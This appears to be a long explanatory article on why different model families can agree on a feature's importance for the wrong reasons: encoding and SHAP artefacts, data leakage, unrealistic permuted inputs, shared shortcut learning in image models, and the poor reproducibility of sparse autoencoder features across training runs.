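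Redundancy is harder to detect than the lender's example suggests. Correlations between pairs of columns reveal near copies, but they can miss a column whose information is spread across several others. One test is to predict the disputed feature from all the other features. If the predictions are accurate, researchers should treat the feature and its best predictors as a group. Shuffling these columns together keeps their values matched, which avoids the unrealistic combinations that made the cancelling pair look important.

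A researcher can test for interactions by preventing a tree ensemble from using them. XGBoost has a setting that lists which features may interact, and limiting each tree to one split prevents all interactions. If the restricted ensemble loses accuracy and its scores move towards the linear model's, the original ensemble was using a real interaction that the linear model missed. If the scores move but the accuracy stays the same, the interaction may have been noise. If neither changes much, the original ensemble and the linear model may differ because of a threshold or curve in a single feature, which the restricted ensemble can still fit. Adding age-band columns to the linear model, for example, would test for that.

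A test for a false finding can miss a small loss of accuracy, because accuracy also varies between data splits. The researcher should remove the feature on many splits and compare the loss with that variation. If there is still no loss, the claim that the feature adds information about the label has little support. The first model may still use the feature, and someone auditing it for discrimination should report that, whatever the second model does.

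## How can the analysis itself make models agree?

A feature can appear important in two classifiers even if it carries no information about the label. This can happen when a researcher encodes the data the same way for both, explains both with the same method, or lets test data influence the training of both. Changing the model family doesn't fix any of these problems.

### A useless column that five families ranked first

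In *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction*, González (2026) studied fragments of mutated proteins, called peptides, that appear on the surface of tumour cells. Some provoke an immune response, and designers of personalised cancer vaccines want to predict which ones. Of the 199 peptides in the dataset, 129 had provoked a response in laboratory tests and 70 had not. Seven columns describe each peptide. They include its length, the position of the mutation, the gene it came from and its HLA allele, the variant of the molecule that displays it to immune cells.

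González trained twelve families of classifier and calculated each feature's share of the total SHAP attribution.

| Families | Gene's share | HLA allele's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three linear models, a support vector machine and a neural network | 68.7% to 81.7% | 8.4% to 14.3% |
| Six tree-based families | 0.0% to 3.7% | 36.9% to 59.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.4% | 23.2% |

The first five families agreed, but they are less varied than their names suggest. The support vector machine that González explained used a linear setting, so the five were in effect four linear models and one small neural network. A researcher who checked the logistic regression against the neural network would have found that the gene received 69% of the attribution in the regression and 72% in the network, which looks like strong confirmation from a different kind of model.

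To test whether the gene helped prediction, González removed its column and repeated the whole cross-validation. The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5. The mean across the twelve families fell only from 0.719 to 0.714, and six families did slightly better without the gene. Removing the HLA allele as well lowered the mean to 0.629, and every family lost accuracy.

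González then ran a null control, shuffling the gene names among the peptides to keep each name's frequency but break any link with the immune response. González retrained the models on the shuffled data and recalculated the SHAP scores, repeating this five times per family. In four of the five families that had ranked the gene first, the shuffled column received almost the same share as the real one, with real-to-shuffled ratios between 0.98 and 1.04. In the six tree-based families, by contrast, the HLA allele's real share was 2.3 to 4.3 times its shuffled share.

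### One weight per category

This happens because these models use one-hot encoding, which turns the gene column into 173 columns, one for each gene name. Each column contains a 1 for peptides from that gene and a 0 for all others. Only three genes appear more than twice, together accounting for 12 peptides, so 153 of the 173 must appear exactly once.

Suppose every peptide comes from a different gene and half of the peptides provoke a response. A linear model can then move its prediction for one peptide towards the correct label by adjusting the weight of that peptide's gene, without changing its other predictions. Say it gives a weight of +1 to the gene of every peptide that provoked a response and −1 to the rest. The average weight is zero, so the gene feature's SHAP score is +1 or −1 for every peptide, and its mean absolute score is 1. If the researcher shuffles the gene names and retrains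 the model, each peptide has a new gene name that no other peptide shares. The model can again give each name a weight of +1 or −1 to match its peptide's label, so the mean absolute score is still 1.

A common HLA allele gives the model much less freedom. The most common one appears in 80 of the 199 peptides, so a single weight has to fit all 80. After shuffling, those 80 are a random selection of peptides, and the weight tends towards zero.

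The SHAP scores were still a fair description of the trained models, whose output does change with the gene. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye point out in *Null importance* (2026) that a model can depend on a feature that does not lower the achievable error. The SHAP and ablation results therefore do not contradict each other.

The ablation result was also nearly inevitable. When one of the 153 peptides with a unique gene is in the test data, no training peptide shares its gene, so the model can't have learned a useful weight for that gene. González therefore showed that gene names don't help on a dataset of this size, but not whether the source gene matters biologically.

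Standardising the features may have strengthened the effect. González rescaled each column to a standard deviation of 1 for all five families. If this included the one-hot columns, as the description suggests, the single 1 in the column of a gene seen once became about 14, while a 1 in the column of the most common allele became about 1.2. Many models penalise large weights to prevent memorisation, but a small weight multiplied by 14 can still change a prediction a great deal. All five families used the same encoding and rescaling, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

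Settings also help to explain why the tree-based families agreed with each other. The single decision tree had to leave at least five peptides in each final group, the two forest methods at least three and LightGBM at least ten. Ignoring the gene was correct, but these four models could not have separated out a gene that appears only once. AdaBoost, for which González lists no such minimum, gave the gene the largest share of the six, 3.7%.

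Adding a tree ensemble therefore won't always solve the problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a known tendency of tree-based importance measures to favour columns with many categories, especially in small samples. González points out that replacing each category with the rate of positive labels among its training examples prevents this artefact. But this encoding can leak labels into the features. If a gene appears only once, its rate is that peptide's own label, unless the researcher calculates the rate from other peptides.

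Encoding can matter for columns with few categories too. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that explanations change with how a researcher encodes age or race. Two families trained on the same age bands may agree about age partly because of where the bands begin and end.

### Designing a null control

González's control is simple enough to add to almost any cross-model check, but five shuffles are too few for a formal test. If a column is meaningless, its real score has a one-in-six chance of being higher than all five shuffled scores. With 19 shuffles, the chance falls to one in twenty.

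González also shuffled all three categorical columns (gene, HLA allele and tumour type) together and compared features' shares of the total score. A feature's share can rise just because another feature's score has fallen, so a ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the gene's score stayed the same. Shuffling one column at a time and comparing raw scores would avoid this.

The control result was unclear for the support vector machine. The real gene column received 1.45 times the share of the shuffled one, but González notes that the shuffled runs for this model varied implausibly little and draws no conclusion from them. The gene may have carried some information for this model, since balanced accuracy fell from 0.733 to 0.713 without it, but with 199 peptides a change that small could easily be chance.

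A feature can also fail the control and still be useful. In the five families with one weight per category, the HLA allele's real share was on average only 1.03 times its shuffled share. Yet all five lost accuracy when González removed the allele from models that already lacked the gene. The memorised gene weights probably took up so much of the attribution that the allele's contribution did not stand out. A null control can show that a high score could arise without real signal, but establishing that the signal is absent requires a further test.

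The control must also remove only the link under test. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) describes a control that failed to do this. The study ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a fault, giving each line the highest score among its features. The planned control replaced the learned scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. But the highest random number tends to be larger for lines with more features, averaging 0.5 for a line with one feature and 0.9 for a line with nine, so the random ranking still reflected how many features each line had. The researchers added a second control that shuffled the learned scores among the features, which preserved the spread of scores and the structure of the code.

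### When the test data leaks into training

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define data leakage as a spurious relationship between the features and the label that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. A typical cause is test information reaching the model during training. By May 2024, a running list at Princeton University included 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

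Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gives figures for a study that predicted the outbreak of civil war. The study reported that a random forest far outperformed three older logistic regressions. More than 95% of the values in its test set were missing, and the researchers had filled the gaps in the training and test data together. The method had access to the test outcomes, so the values it filled in contained clues to them.

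Kapoor and Narayanan reran the models with and without this error. The scores below are the probability that a model ranks a random case of war above a random case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | With leakage | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
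| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.64 |

Both families scored much higher with leakage, and the forest gained the most. The filled-in values for peace fell within narrow ranges, which a forest can isolate but a logistic regression with one weight per feature can't. Kapoor and Narayanan also had to use a different method to fill in values, because the original couldn't handle columns with no values in the test set. That change may explain some of the drop in scores when the leakage was removed.

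Leakage of this kind can also distort a feature finding. The forest's most important feature was the share of agricultural exports in a country's economy. This feature's recorded values overlapped considerably between war and peace, but the values that the original method filled in for the training data had no overlap between the two. Much of the feature's apparent importance may therefore have come from the filled-in values.

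Leakage can help one family of classifier and not another. In a second study that reused the filled-in data, two random forests scored about 0.90 with leakage and 0.74 without it, while a logistic regression scored 0.77 with leakage and 0.79 without it. A cross-model check might have raised suspicion there, because only one family benefited.

The families agreed most closely in a third study, where the leak was in the columns themselves. Some columns recorded the outcome in another form, such as the number of civil wars that another dataset listed as in progress. Five of the six families were 98.3% to 99.0% accurate. After corrections, none did better than 97.5%, the accuracy of repeating the previous year's outcome.

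Shuffling one column of the finished data would not expose leakage, because it destroys the leaked information along with any real signal. The models predict better with the original column than with the shuffled one, so the column looks genuine. The researcher can detect a fault in the processing by shuffling the outcomes before filling any gaps and then rerunning everything. If the models still predict the shuffled outcomes better than chance on the test data, information is leaking. This test would still miss the column of wars in progress, because shuffling the outcomes also breaks their link to that column. Finding that leak requires knowing what the column records, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify every feature they use.

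### Inputs that could not exist

Permutation importance and many versions of SHAP rely on altered inputs, which may be impossible when features are linked. In González's data, for example, changing a peptide's length but not its mutation position can produce a peptide nine units long with a mutation at position ten.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested permutation importance on artificial data with ten features and a numeric target with a known formula. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. When the features were unrelated, permutation importance gave the same ranking for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. Hooker and Mentch then gave two of the features with a weight of 1 a correlation of 0.9, without changing the formula. For the forest and the network, this pair now ranked above the other three features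 with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear model's ranking did not change.

When two features rise and fall together, the training data contain almost no examples in which one is high and the other low. Shuffling one of the features creates many such examples. A forest then bases its predictions on training examples that may be quite unlike the altered input, while networks trained on similar data give widely varying predictions for it. In both cases the predictions change a lot, which makes the shuffled feature look more important than it is. Two families that work differently can therefore produce the same artefact for different reasons.

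A linear model would have disagreed with the other models here, but whether its answer was right depends on the question. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation and asked what each feature contributes that the others can't. By that measure, linking the two features lowers the correct importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033, because either can largely replace the other. Ordinary permutation overstated their importance in all three families, giving values near 0.167, about five times too high, for the linear model and the network, and even higher values for the forest. When Borgonovo and colleagues allowed only realistic combinations of values, the linear model and the network came close to the correct figures, while the forest's results varied more.

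SHAP can produce similar errors. Borgonovo and colleagues used it to explain a linear regression with interactions that predicted house prices in Boston. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax rate a score of 448. One of the altered inputs used to calculate that score had a predicted price of −1000. Unrealistic inputs had much less effect on a random forest's importance scores, because a forest averages prices from its training data and can't predict a price outside their range. Checking the regression's result with a second model family would have given a useful warning here.

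With images, the altered inputs are often pictures with blacked-out pixels. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many black pixels "dog", which could distort its explanations of real dog pictures. Two networks with the same tendency could agree on the distorted explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains that LIME can also create unrealistic inputs when it changes one-hot columns separately, such as people with two occupations or none. Making LIME replace the whole occupation at once prevents that, but the new occupation may still not fit the person's age or education.

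Some versions of SHAP use only realistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) finds that existing methods of this kind depend too heavily on the distribution of the data and can mislead in other ways. For example, as described earlier, one version of SHAP gave importance to body mass index in a model that did not use it. Ablation avoids impossible inputs because it tests the retrained model only on real cases. Pairing SHAP with ablation, as González did, can therefore expose an artefact that running SHAP on more model families would not, no matter how many were added.

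## Why do different model families learn the same shortcut?

Even when the analysis is sound, two classifiers can agree on a feature that fails on other data. Both models rely on the feature because it helped them predict the labels in the training data.

Suppose a researcher trains classifiers to tell cats from dogs. The intended feature, face shape, gives the right label for 90% of the training images. A photo agency's watermark, found mostly on the dog pictures, gives the right label for 98%. A model that uses only shape makes five times as many training errors as one that uses only the watermark. Any model family that minimises training error and can detect the watermark will therefore favour it, so different families will agree in a cross-model check.

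If the two features' mistakes are independent, the watermark is right in 84% of the cases where they conflict, so a model that uses both is still most accurate when it always follows the watermark. Shape then affects only the model's confidence. A second real feature, independent of shape and just as accurate, would change the best answer when both real features contradict the watermark, because together they would be right more often than it is.

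Now suppose the watermark is reversed in a new set of images, so that it points to the wrong label wherever it used to point to the right one. A model that relies on shape still scores 90%, but one that relies only on the watermark scores 2%, down from 98% on test images from the original source. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports a real example, a pervasive watermark shortcut in ImageNet, and provides a version of the dataset for measuring it.

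### Easy features come first

A model can also rely on a feature because it is easier to learn, even if it predicts the label less well. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove this for a small artificial problem in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match (the XOR problem). The third value equals the label in all but a small share of examples, so using it is less accurate than comparing the first two, which always gives the right label. The remaining values are noise.

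Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples. Neither of the first two values predicts the label by itself, but the third does, so the network begins to rely on it from the earliest adjustments. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the third value's influence grows exponentially. The network soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which leaves little error to drive further learning, and the XOR rule remains suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails. This happens even when there is roughly enough data for the network to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

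The proof covers a two-layer network trained on fresh examples at every step. It also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer, so the shortcut is only slightly less accurate than the real rule. If the share of exceptions stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule as well. It keeps the shortcut and uses separate groups of units for the two.

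Other families would probably rely on the third value too. A logistic regression can't represent the XOR rule, so the third value is the only useful one it has. A decision tree that picks one split at a time gains nothing by splitting on the first or second value alone, so it would also start with the third. All three families would rely on the same feature, for different reasons, and miss the better XOR rule.

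Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the speed of learning in another way. Their starting point is the neural tangent kernel, which records how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. The kernel can be split into components called eigenfunctions, each with a strength λ, its eigenvalue. In the simplest case, the remaining error along a component after training time *t* is

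e^(−ηλ*t*)

times its initial size, where η is the learning rate. Suppose one component is ten times as strong as another. By the time training has removed 99% of the error along the stronger component, it has removed only 37% along the weaker one.

Lim and colleagues assume that the data form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters with the shortcut, such as waterbirds photographed over water. For a linear network, which has layers but no non-linear functions, they prove that larger clusters produce stronger components. The network therefore learns the shortcut first.

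The shortcut can also keep its influence after training ends. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

*w* = π*m* / (*v* + π*m*²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero and *v* is the average variance within clusters. With *m* and *v* both equal to 1, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 10% gets 0.09. With no variance, both would get a weight of 1. The scatter within clusters is therefore what lets the majority keep its advantage.

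These proofs don't apply to ordinary non-linear networks, but Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with a small non-linear network and a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The shortcuts predicted the labels less well than the intended features but matched the strongest components better. In a linear network, those components depend only on the data, which would explain why networks with different architectures learn the same feature first. In a non-linear network they also depend on the architecture, so different families could learn features in different orders.

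Theorists disagree about what happens later in training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, treat training examples as players competing to steer the network. They conclude that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours the intended features. This seems to contradict the XOR result, where training on batches still produced a network that relied on the shortcut, but Li and colleagues assume that separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended feature have already formed. In the XOR proof, the shortcut suppresses the intended feature before that can happen.

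Under both theories, a network learns the shortcut first. When Li and colleagues trained a network on coloured digits, it learned the colour quickly and the shape of the digit only later. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. Two networks may therefore share a shortcut partly because researchers trained them the same way, and stopping both early would make a shared shortcut more likely.

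### A shortcut planted in four networks

Researchers can test how widely a shortcut spreads by planting one. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) did this with three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and the more modern ConvNeXt-T) and a transformer (DeiT-Ti), all pretrained on ImageNet.

The experiments used three shortcuts. In CIFAR-10, the photographs had a handwritten digit blended into the corner, with a different digit for each class. In Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the background matched the type of bird. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the images were chosen so that gender predicted hair colour. The shortcut held in 127 of every 128 training images. The table shows error rates on test images where the shortcut did not predict the label, first for networks trained without the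 shortcut and then for networks trained with it.

| Network | Digit in the corner | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 3.4% → 17.5% | 2.0% → 19.9% | 5.8% → 20.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3% → 25.3% | 2.1% → 18.2% | 5.9% → 19.4% |
| VGG-11 | 7.2% → 52.4% | 2.5% → 25.3% | 6.0% → 21.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.9% → 11.6% | 0.8% → 10.9% | 5.8% → 20.8% |

Every network learned every shortcut, but none relied completely on any of them. A network that used only the digit would have been wrong on 90% of the test images, and one that used only the background or gender would have been wrong on half. The four networks' error rates were within two percentage points of each other with the gender shortcut, but VGG made more than four times as many errors as ConvNeXt with the digit.

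That difference may have less to do with architecture than it seems. The networks ranked in the same order by error rate with and without the digit, and the shortcut multiplied each network's error rate by between five and seven. Networks that are better at recognising the objects may rely less on the digit.

The data had a large effect on all four architectures. When Tsoy and Konstantinov applied the shortcut to 15 of every 16 images, leaving more exceptions to learn from, the second error rate in each pair fell by roughly half. Rare exceptions therefore gave some protection in every architecture.

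They also trained parts of each network on images with the shortcut and the rest on images without it, to find which layers were responsible for the reliance on the shortcut. In every architecture, the earlier layers made the shortcut easier to use, and the last layer caused most of the drop in the use of real features. Training only the last layer on images without the shortcut removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. The layers below it had evidently kept most of the information about the real features, even though the network used little of it to produce its answers.

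The architectures differed in where they represented the shortcut. In the transformer, about 80% of the corner digit's effect came from the second and third of six blocks of layers. In VGG and ConvNeXt, about 70% came from the fourth block. Two networks can therefore share a shortcut even if comparing the same layer in each shows little similarity.

### When families prefer different cues

Networks can depend on the same shortcut to different degrees. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports how well six networks recognised waterbirds over water and over land. Moving the birds to land lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points for CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, and by 25 points for DeiT. The drop was 15 to 19 points for DINO, Swin and MaxViT, and less than 3 for DINOv2.

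CLIP and DINOv2 are both transformers, so the largest difference in the comparison is probably due mostly to training. A researcher who picked a second network only for its architecture could easily overlook the effect of training, even though comparing CLIP with DINOv2 would have a good chance of exposing the background shortcut.

Even the last step of classification can change which cues mislead a model. *From What to How* (2025) compares two ways of classifying images with CLIP's image features. One picks the class whose name best matches the image, and the other trains a linear classifier on the features. Matching names was more robust to misleading objects and backgrounds. But it did worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing in the image, so neither method was safer in general.

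Differences between networks may also depend on the image. Fatima et al. (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that most of the pretrained models they tested relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre. A comparison on large, centred objects could therefore miss a shortcut that most of the models use on harder images.

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Planted shortcuts show what networks can learn, but not which shortcuts they pick up from ordinary data. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that were enough to make a network report a class even when the object was absent.

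The researchers began with one network, a ResNet50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. For each class, they split the network's score into components that varied independently across the training images. They then started from a plain grey image and altered it to increase one component at a time. With an ordinary network this would produce meaningless noise, but with the robust one it produced recognisable objects. For one component of the "hummingbird" class, the resulting image showed a bird feeder but no bird.

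A person reviewed ten components per class, looking at the generated image, the five training images that activated the component most, and heat maps of the regions responsible. This took about 13 hours for the whole dataset. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. A feeder was clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% showed part of one.

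Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set called Spurious ImageNet. It has 75 images for each of 100 features, and every image shows the feature without the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird, graffiti without a freight car or a flag without a flagpole. The score, the same measure as in the civil war study, is the probability that a network rates a random image of the real object as more likely to belong to the class than a random image of the spurious feature alone. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for three architectures. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

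| Architecture | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Training on the larger collection helped all three, probably in part because it has separate labels for some of the spurious objects. A network that has to tell "bird feeder" from "hummingbird" can't treat them as the same thing. Some of the benefit disappeared after further training on ordinary ImageNet.

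The scores support the claim that the training set contributes to the problem, but they don't establish that it is the main cause. Neuhaus and colleagues infer that the problem lies mainly in the training set, not the classifier, because every network trained only on ImageNet scored well below 1. Networks can learn the shortcut only if the data contains it, and changing the data reduced their reliance on it. But the networks trained only on ImageNet, excluding the robust ones, ranged from 0.748 to 0.882, a spread at least as large as most of the gains from changing the data. Even within one family, the same training set can evidently produce quite different degrees of reliance. A ResNet50 scored 0.851, while a ResNet101, a deeper network of the same design, scored 0.748.

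A network can also score high and still have a serious problem, because the score compares probabilities and doesn't take the network's final answer into account. The ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections scored 0.93 for "quill", yet it labelled more than 70% of the images of handwriting as quills. It was only slightly less confident about them than about real quills. For "puck", it labelled every image without a puck as a puck. In many training images the puck is tiny or out of sight, so the network had learned to recognise hockey players and the rink.

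### Images chosen because they fool classifiers

The way the researchers chose the test images exaggerates some of the agreement. They searched nine million photographs and kept an image only if at least two of four networks (the robust ResNet50, a ResNeXt101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B) had already mistaken it for the class. These four networks are therefore bound to do badly on the selected images.

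Suppose each of the four networks misclassifies 20% of the bird feeder images, and their mistakes are independent. Then 18% of the images will be misclassified by at least two networks. If a researcher keeps only those images, each network will be wrong on 54% of them on average, even though the networks have no shared tendency to make mistakes. A fifth network with the same error rate and independent mistakes would still be wrong on only 20%.

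Networks outside the four therefore provide a cleaner test. All four are convolutional, so transformers are the most informative. Transformers trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.85 and 0.88, compared with 0.78 to 0.83 for the three ordinary networks that helped choose the images. Some of those three networks' apparent reliance on the shortcuts may come from the selection. But the transformers were still far from perfect, even though the images should have been easy because none of them showed the object. This is good evidence that the shortcuts extend beyond the networks used to find them.

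The test images are unusually misleading, so results on them don't show how often an ordinary picture of a bird feeder would fool a transformer. Neuhaus and colleagues also collected 30 images without using any network to filter them, ten each of feeders, the buildings and canals that accompany gondolas, and American flags. The robust ResNet50 predicted the missing object in 21 of them. But they had found the features in that same network, and they tested only it and a corrected version of it. Testing other families on a larger unfiltered set would be a simple way to find out how often they make the same mistake.

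*Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes 124 types of spurious correlation identified from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images. Because GPT-4o's mistakes were used to find these correlations, other models' results on examples of them are better evidence of a shared shortcut than GPT-4o's own.

### Do newer models still use them?

The networks in the original comparison date from early 2023 or before. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that accept images, asking questions such as "Is there a hummingbird in the image?" On Spurious ImageNet, whose images were chosen without using any of these models, Qwen2-VL wrongly answered yes for 9.5% of the images, Llama-3.2 for 11.0% and LLaVA for 12.5%. Without the spurious feature, the rates were about 1% to 2%.

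Hosseini and colleagues also tested more models on the same 100 classes, using images and cues they chose themselves. They used GPT-4 to list objects that often appear alongside each class, and an object detector to find images with and without these cues. When the class was absent, Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, wrongly reported it in 18.8% of images with the cue and 1.9% of images without it. When the class was present, the model recognised it in 97.0% of images with the cue and 83.3% without.

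These figures overstate the typical effect because Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect for each model and class. They warn against using the results to rank models for the same reason. The higher error rate of Qwen3.5 therefore doesn't show that newer models are worse, and the version they tested was small. None of the models tested is among the strongest available in late 2026. Comparisons with random cues suggest that the effects are larger than chance would produce.

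The shortcut may come from the models' image components. When Hosseini and colleagues trained logistic regressions on image features without a language model, recognition fell by a similar amount when the usual surroundings were missing. Two language models from different developers could therefore share a visual shortcut if their image components learned from similar pictures.

In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) edit one property of a photograph at a time and check whether the classifier's prediction changes, rather than choosing images by whether they fool a network. They tested a linear classifier that used features from DINOv3, a recent image network, to tell freight cars from passenger cars. Adding or removing graffiti could change the prediction, the same shortcut that Neuhaus and colleagues had found for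 freight cars in the robust ResNet50. Railway tracks could also change it, which Neuhaus and colleagues had not reported.

The shortcut reduced accuracy only slightly in this case. The classifier's average accuracy across images with and without tracks was 96.4%, and correcting for the tracks raised it to 97.2%. But the classifier only had to choose between two kinds of railway car, so the result may not hold for one with a thousand classes.

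## Do features found inside one neural network recur in others?

Editing the graffiti in an image of a railway car can show that a network's output depends on graffiti, but not how the network represents it. Researchers can also look for the feature inside each network. They then have to match features across the networks, which is difficult even for two analyses of the same network.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

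Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. A single number is a poor feature because, like the image unit described earlier, it can respond to unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has numbers in the list, so each feature is a direction involving many numbers.

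A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. From the activity *h*, it computes

*z* = σ(*Ah* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

The list *z* gives the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The TopK version keeps only the *k* largest. Each column of the matrix *D* is one feature's direction, so *ĥ* is a sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. Training adjusts *A*, *D*, *a* and *b* until *ĥ* is close to *h*. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for GPT-2's 768 numbers, with 64 active at a time.

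An autoencoder's features come without labels, so another language model usually reads the text that activates a feature most and writes a label for it. Similar labels are weak evidence that two models share a feature. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found that features labelled for a topic missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in English. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared the labels of features that respond to a single word, and for 24% of those in GPT-2 they found a feature in Google's Gemma with a similar label.

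### Finding a feature's counterpart

Researchers can compare two dictionaries of the same layer by measuring the cosine similarity between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common threshold for a match is 0.7. This is strict, because among 16,384 uniformly random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

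Directions in two different models can't be compared directly, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of them. Researchers can instead run both models on the same text and pair the features whose strengths correlate best. Or they can train one dictionary for both models, so that feature 500 is the same feature in both from the start.

### The same model with a new seed

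Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, for *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Both saw the same text in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. A feature counted as shared if it matched the same counterpart in the other autoencoder by both encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. When nine autoencoders were trained from different starting weights, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features.

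Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so a clear meaning doesn't show that a feature will reappear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries. This is well above 42%, but they used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser rule that compared only the directions in *D*. Most features reappeared either nearly always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

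As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activity space with every seed, so they were not just noise. Suppose some of a model's activity varies in three dimensions, and one dictionary describes it with the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. These axes are also perpendicular and span the same space, but none has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis in the first set, so all three features fail the 0.7 threshold.

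### Does more data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their features against those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. The table gives the share of features in two types of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B that passed Paulo and Belrose's test.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
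|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

More data clearly helped separate runs find the same features, even after reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activity well with features that another run would not find.

These figures measure progress towards one reference dictionary, not whether features recur with a new seed. They may also be too favourable. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched features, and in two of them the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of positions, that would be extremely unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

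More data alone may not make separate runs find the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that small and large samples eventually lead to the same features, but only if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. In the example with three axes, both dictionaries could be equally good, in which case no amount of data would favour one over the other. Paulo and Belrose used eight billion tokens, sixteen times as many as Ghosh and colleagues' reference, and still only 42% of the features appeared in both runs.

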